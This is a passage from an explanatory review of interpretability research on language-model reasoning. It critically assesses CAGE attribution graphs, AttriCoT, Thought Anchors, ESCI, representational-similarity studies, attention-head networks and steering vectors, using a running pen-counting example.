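Adding the prompt maps for "7" and "12" doesn't work. The sum gives 0.43 to "3", 0.57 to "4" and 0.42 to "5", so the largest of the three numbers gets the lowest score. Real methods usually score the probability of the token "12" instead of the size of the number. Their shares would differ, but they have the same problem.

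### CAGE: passing influence back to the prompt

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (December 2025) turn this calculation into a general method called CAGE, which works with any attribution method that can score each earlier token's influence on a generated token.

1. For each generated token i, the chosen method scores every earlier token j, including the ones the model wrote. These scores form a table T.
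2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the weights leading into each generated token add up to 1:

   Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0)

3. It treats the tokens as points in a graph and the weights as arrows from earlier tokens to later ones.
4. It adds up the influence along every path:

   Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here, I is the identity matrix, A holds the direct influence, A² holds the influence that passes through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum has a finite number of nonzero terms because arrows only point forward in the text. In our example, the row of Y for "12" gives 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12 to the three prompt numbers. To explain several generated tokens, CAGE adds their rows. For long texts, it can use sentences instead of tokens.

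Step 2 discards negative scores and the overall size of the scores. On "not good, sponsored", integrated gradients from an empty baseline gives model A's words scores of 0, −1 and +2, which CAGE would turn into weights of 0, 0 and 1. If a model wrote a verdict and then a recommendation based on it, CAGE would trace the recommendation back to "sponsored" and leave out the criticism. The weights add up to 1 however small the original scores were, so a word that hardly depended on the earlier text looks as firmly determined as "12".

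Walker and Ewetz accept these losses because negative and unscaled scores can explode or flip sign as they pass through the graph. In a test on Qwen 3 8B where lower scores are better, CAGE scored 0.186 with both restrictions and 0.214 without them. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction of how influence spreads through the text, not an interpretation of the model's internal computation.

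### What CAGE's wins mean

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual approach, which adds up the direct prompt scores and ignores the links between generated tokens. They used five scoring methods, two Llama 3 models (3B and 8B), two Qwen 3 models (4B and 8B) and three datasets. MorehopQA has questions that require several facts from a long text. In Facts, the model must list three of nine claims. The third dataset consists of maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in.

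The main test was a deletion test, in which a program replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text tokens, highest score first, and measured the probability of the original output after each step. The area under the resulting curve is small if the probability falls early. CAGE won all 40 comparisons for the two 8B models on MorehopQA and Facts, with an average gain of 11%, and all 40 on the maths problems across the four models, with an average gain of 16%.

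The 40 comparisons aren't independent, since they reuse the same examples and each appears under two closely related measures. Some improvements are also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 for one method on Facts. But the direction is so consistent that the links between generated tokens clearly help rank the sentences of a prompt. The table shows one measure for Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA (lower is better).

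| Scoring method | Direct prompt scores | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Replace a sentence, measure the shift in all next-token probabilities | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| Replace a sentence with text from another model | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Replace a sentence, measure the drop in the output's probability | 0.305 | 0.230 |

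The scoring method matters at least as much as the graph, because the graph multiplies scores and so can't correct poor ones. All three methods that replace sentences beat integrated gradients combined with CAGE, even when they use only direct prompt scores.

A deletion test can show that a sentence in the prompt supports the output, but it can't show whether the model used that sentence directly or through text it had already written. Imagine a second model that also writes "Ana and Ben have 7" but ignores the 7 and adds 3, 4 and 5 from the prompt. The correct prompt scores for "12" would be 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12 for both models, and deleting sentences from the prompt would have the same effect on both. To tell them apart, we can change the written 7 to 8 and let each model continue. The first would write 13, while the second would still write 12.

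On the maths problems, Walker and Ewetz also measured how many of the relevant sentences got a suitable share of the attribution. With four relevant sentences, an equal share is 25%, and any share from 12.5% to 37.5% counts as correct. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. But this measure favours maps that spread attribution evenly. In the paper's example, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, so a map that gave every sentence the same score would get a perfect result. Passing influence through a graph tends to spread it out, which may explain part of the gain.

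An example from Facts should be read with similar caution. The researchers drew a list of claims at random and scored it as if the model had written it. When they asked why the output contained the second and third claims, CAGE also highlighted the first claim in the prompt. They take this as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has already listed to avoid repeating it. That is possible, but the model didn't choose these claims, so it never had to avoid a repetition.

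### Changing the steps themselves

Two other methods intervene on the written steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT, which divides a model's written reasoning into units, such as sentences, and fits an equation to each. The equation predicts the unit's log probability from the units before it, much as LIME predicts a score from the words left in a text. By default, AttriCoT leaves out one earlier unit at a time to see how the probability changes.

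On five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's scores were consistently more faithful than those of the alternatives. The first and last steps had a special influence, and models also seemed to refer back to the prompt in the middle and later parts of their reasoning. The paper lists the linear equations and the leave-one-out default as limitations. With leave-one-out, if a model writes "7" twice, removing either copy may change nothing, so both would get a score near zero even though the model needs one of them.

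*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by its effect on the final answer. The researchers had the model continue from the original sentence and from a replacement with a different meaning, then compared the final answers. They did this across 100 continuations because the model picks its tokens partly at random. They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. A few sentences had far more influence than the others, and the model typically used them to set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step.

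This is better evidence about reasoning than a map of the prompt, because it changes the step in question. But a new sentence can change more than we intend. If we replace "Ana and Ben have 7" with "Let me start with Cleo", the model may still reach 12 another way. The original sentence will then seem unimportant, even though the model relied on it the first time.

### When only the text is visible

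Many commercial models return text without probabilities, which rules out all the methods above except comparing final answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case, called ESCI. One network learns from many of the target model's prompts and responses to recognise which prompt sentences and response sentences belong together. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen response sentence while leaving out as little relevant text as possible.

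To test ESCI, Rezaee and colleagues asked models to write biographies from lists of facts. They ran each target model once with only the selected facts and once with only the others. A separate classifier estimated how strongly each new biography supported the original sentence. The table shows the difference between the estimates for the two runs, which should be large if the selected facts were the right ones.

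| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Matching words between facts and sentence | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Asking the target model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME on sentences, text access only | 0.131 | 0.250 |

ESCI selects useful facts, but LIME does slightly better on both models. Rezaee and colleagues report that ESCI beats the target models' own explanations, but it does so only for Llama. When they instead used a model that compares sentences by meaning, simple word matching beat ESCI by a wide margin (0.240 against 0.023 on Llama), which they attribute to direct overlap between the words.

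ESCI's main advantage is that it needs fewer requests to the target model when there are many prompts to explain. LIME sent 1,000 requests for each prompt, whereas ESCI needed 20,000 for training and none afterwards, so ESCI uses fewer in total after 20 prompts. The drawback is that ESCI never tests how the target model's output changes when the prompt at hand is changed. It can learn that questions about pens usually go with answers about pens, but it can't detect when the model does something unusual with one prompt. It also links the chosen sentence directly to the prompt and doesn't score the steps in between. Rezaee and colleagues leave checking written reasoning to future work.

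### Similar activations, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for signs of shared reasoning in language models' activations instead of their text. They compared 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and checked some results on two models with about 70 billion. They gave each model 200 problems in each of four areas: maths, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem and used CKA to compare every pair of models.

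They then sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. The models were more similar on hard problems (at most 4 models correct), where the average CKA was 0.897, than on easy ones (at least 10 correct), where it was 0.830. SVCCA showed the same pattern, with 0.847 and 0.793. We would expect the opposite if the models had become similar because they had learned the same way of reasoning. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than where they agreed (0.906).

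Usama and Chang conclude that the models process the input similarly but reason differently. They suggest that attention spreads more evenly over a problem the models can't solve, which makes their activations more alike. However, this pattern isn't general.

| Area | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday situations | +0.007 |
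| Maths | −0.122 |

These four differences average only 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all problems together. Part of the overall difference may therefore arise because the hard and easy problems have different mixes of areas. Usama and Chang suggest that maths is the exception because few methods give the right answer, so successful models have to work alike. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

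We also can't infer much about learning from the size of the scores, because CKA was higher between untrained versions of the models (0.864) than between the trained ones (0.612). Ordinary CKA rises with fewer examples, as we saw with random activations. CKA was 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved, but almost any two models would score high on five examples. The "same answer" and "different answer" groups contained different numbers of problems, so their scores are hard to compare.

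Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer from which a probe could predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA between the models was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as the models processing the input similarly and then reasoning differently. But late layers prepare the next token, and models with different vocabularies and answer formats may differ there even if they solved the problem in the same way. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

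A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model's answer was correct, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the directions the probe used, only 1.5% of answers changed in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. They conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. That may be right, but information about whether an answer is likely to be correct isn't the same as the information that produces the answer. For example, removing information about how easy a sum is could leave the model's answer unchanged.

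The study records activations just before the model writes its first token and measures agreement by final answers, so none of these measurements captures the reasoning itself. Its most useful result is that large language models, like models A and B, can have very similar activations and still answer differently.

Similarity between models' representations can still predict behaviour. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 276 pairs of models play games and write texts together. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. The most similar pairs guessed about 66% more words than the least similar ones. More similar pairs also wrote less original texts. But the link was strongest in the early layers, so Potter and colleagues suspect it comes from a shared understanding of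 words. Two models can share that understanding without following the same reasoning steps.

### Networks of attention heads

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, used a variant of SVCCA to compare attention heads within a single model. They recorded the activity of every head while the model answered 400 puzzles about abstract rules. For each pair of heads, they ran SVCCA's usual steps, transformed the resulting correlations to give strong ones more weight, and added them up. They then linked the 25% of pairs with the highest totals to form a network of heads.

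They wanted to know whether this network is a "small world", in which the neighbours of a head tend to be linked to each other and any two heads are only a few links apart. Studies of brain activity have associated this structure with higher intelligence. The small-world index is

SWI = (C / C_random) · (E / E_random)

C is the average share of a head's neighbours that are linked to each other. E is the average of 1 divided by the number of links between two heads. The random values come from networks whose links are shuffled so that every head keeps the same number of links.

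The table gives the results for the easier puzzles. Loss is low when a model assigns a high probability to the correct answer.

| Model | Loss per answer token | SWI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.082 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.095 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.114 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.138 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.169 | 0.92 |

The two columns rank the models in exactly opposite orders, but sorting the models by parameter count would also put both columns in order, apart from the tie at 8 billion. Larger models are better at most things and differ in many ways, including their number of heads. Huang and colleagues found the same relationship across seven stages in the training of a single model, Pythia-6.9B, which rules out size as the cause. But almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with performance. To separate these explanations,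 we would need models of the same size and general ability that differ in their small-world index.

Huang and colleagues also tested the idea by pruning a model, or setting some of its weights to zero. They spared heads that link mostly to others in their own closely connected group. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was up to 20% lower than with other methods that pruned the same total amount.

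Pruning is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than the correlation, but the main test used Wikipedia text, which mostly measures general language ability. One of the reasoning tests used grid puzzles and counted how often the pruned Qwen3 8B got the shape of the output grid wrong. When the task was to fill in enclosed areas, the error rate was 6.1% before pruning, 28.7% after pruning with the new method, and 34.3% after uniform pruning. The spared heads do seem to matter to the model's performance, but a grid of the right shape can still contain the wrong answer.

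Suppose one model solves our pen problem as (3 + 4) + 5 and another as 3 + (4 + 5). Both reach 12, but the first computes 7 on the way and the second computes 9. Their CKA or small-world index could be the same or different for many reasons, so we can learn which sum a model computes only by looking for that intermediate result and then changing it.

### Pushing a model towards a step

Concept vectors allow such changes inside the model. The vector can be the same kind of direction that TCAV uses, for example the average activation during one kind of step minus the average elsewhere. TCAV estimates the effect of an extremely small move along it. Steering makes a real move and lets the model continue:

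new h = h + αv

Here h is a layer's activation, v is the vector added to it, and α sets the strength and sign of the addition. In model A, adding the sponsorship vector (0, 1) to the activation for "not good" raises the score from −1 to 1 and makes the verdict positive. In model B, the same addition leaves the score at −1.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) applies this to DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers made vectors for behaviours such as backtracking (dropping an approach and trying another), expressing uncertainty and testing an idea on examples. When they tested each vector on 50 new tasks, adding it made its behaviour more frequent and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. Most of the behaviours had clearly different directions.

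A correlation could not have shown this, because a direction that is active whenever a model backtracks may only reflect the problem's difficulty. Pushing along the direction and pushing against it both have the expected effect, which makes that explanation much less likely.

The vector could still work simply by making words like "wait" more likely. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tests this. The researchers made a backtracking vector from the activations of a base model, which had no special training in reasoning, and found that it could induce backtracking in a version trained to reason. They then multiplied the vector by the map that turns activations into logits, to see which tokens it directly makes more likely. The effect on backtracking words was too weak to explain the change in behaviour, so they conclude that the vector represents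 something more abstract.

Such experiments also need a control that pushes by the same length in a random direction, to check whether any disturbance would make the model hesitate. The strength α matters too, because a large push can create activations that never occur in normal use, and the model's response to them may have little to do with how it usually reasons.

We also need to know whether more backtracking in the text means more checking. In the pen problem, we could change the model's first step to "Ana and Ben have 8" and then use the vector to steer it towards backtracking. If the model corrects the 8 to 7 and answers 12 more often than it does without steering, the vector affects how it checks its work. If it writes "wait" more often but still answers 13, the vector has changed only the wording of the reasoning.
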